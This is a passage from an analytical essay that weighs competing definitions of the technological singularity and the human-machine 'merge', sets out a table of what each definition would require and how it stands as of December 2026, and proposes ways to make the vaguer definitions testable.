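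Hayles is right that people depend on these systems, but that doesn't make them posthuman in the sense of exceeding what an unmodified human can do. A medieval town depended just as completely on its mill and fields. Her argument also applies to a much earlier period than Gardels needs. She denies that humans were ever the self-contained, rational individuals of Enlightenment philosophy, because they have always been bound up with their surroundings, including their gut bacteria. If that makes people posthuman, they always have been, and the word no longer describes a break.

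Gardels also quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, who thinks that "we are already in the Singularity". Kelly means that people and machines are fusing gradually, without crossing a sudden threshold, and that only later generations will see how much has changed. He may be right, and many large historical changes have happened this way. But he also holds that the singularity is "always near" and has no fixed end. No evidence available today could conflict with his claim, because it describes a process that has already started, can never finish and is invisible to the people in it.

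Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, agrees that something has started but considers it dangerous. Torres traces the idea to a 2017 post in which Altman wrote that humans could be a biological bootloader and then fade away, or could work out "what a successful merge looks like". Altman has suggested that a merge might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. At the other extreme, he told *The New Yorker* in 2016, people would upload their brains to the cloud. He has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose. In May 2026 he wrote, more reassuringly, that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

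Torres has good reason to distrust the change of tone, but the two ends of Altman's merge have very little in common. Millions of people confide in chatbots, but they still have human brains in human bodies, and nobody has uploaded a mind. If both ends count as the merge, it has begun, but by that standard it had also begun by 2017, when Altman wrote in the same post that it was under way because phones and social media were steering people's lives. If the merge means that a person's thinking runs partly on a machine, it has begun only if an external tool can be part of the mind.

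### What each definition would require

The table lists Sandberg's nine meanings, followed by the main definitions that concern people. The middle column gives a sign people could look for.

| Definition | What people would observe | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth rates that keep rising | Met for AI, whose time horizon doubles about twice as fast as METR first estimated; falling growth in population |
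| Self-improving technology | Tools that speed up the making of better tools | Met, as AI writes most of the leading companies' code, but also met by the first machine tools |
| Intelligence explosion | AI that designs its successors without people, each improvement triggering more than one other | Not met; AI does a growing share of AI research, under human direction |
| Emergence of superintelligence | One system that beats the ablest people at every kind of intellectual and creative work | Met in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in all |
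| Prediction horizon | Well-informed forecasts that do no better than guesses | No agreed test; Altman says he cannot predict 2029 with confidence |
| Phase transition | A new kind of individual or organisation that takes over from humans | Not met |
| Complexity disaster | A crisis after which society works by different rules | Not met, unless the slowdown in population growth counts, as Johansen and Sornette suggest |
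| Inflexion point | A lasting change from speeding up to slowing down | Met for population growth; no sign of it in METR's results |
| Infinite progress | Nothing, since nobody can measure an infinite quantity | Cannot be met |
| Kurzweil's merger | People whose thinking runs largely on artificial neurons | Not met; speech implants are still slower than ordinary conversation |
| Martin's break in human evolution | A large, lasting difference between new humans and earlier ones | No sign of it, but Martin set no threshold |
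| Ulam's end of human affairs as people know them | Work, politics and family life that people of 1958 could not recognise | Much has changed, but no agreed test |
| Replacement | Institutions that run just as well without people | Met for some tasks, such as most of the work of formalising proofs; not met for whole institutions |
| Tipping point in augmentation | Augmentation that spreads by itself and is hard to reverse | Not met for implants, which are still in trials |
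| Fusion already under way (Hayles, Kelly) | Nothing that would distinguish it from earlier dependence on technology | Met on its own terms, for as long as people have used tools |

Four of these definitions are too vague to test as they stand: the prediction horizon, Ulam's, Martin's, and the fusion that Hayles and Kelly describe. The phase transition is nearly as vague until someone specifies the new kind of individual. Accelerating change and self-improving technology are easy enough to test, but so many periods of history would fit them that a positive result means little.

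Some of the vague definitions could be made specific enough to test. Researchers could test the prediction horizon by collecting forecasts from well-informed people each year and scoring them five years later. If the scores fell steadily to the level of guesswork and stayed there, people would have reached something like Vinge's horizon. Testing Martin's definition would require choosing a trait, a size of change and a share of the population. For example, the break might be dated to when most adults can, without outside help, solve problems that no unmodified person can solve even after years of teaching. No adult can currently do this.

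The intelligence explosion is the easiest definition to test directly. A company could take its human researchers off one project for six months, let AI do all the work on the next model, and compare the result with a similar project directed by people. If the AI-only project kept pace, and the model it produced could do the same again faster, the feedback loop Good described would have begun. But this result would not satisfy any of the human-centred definitions.
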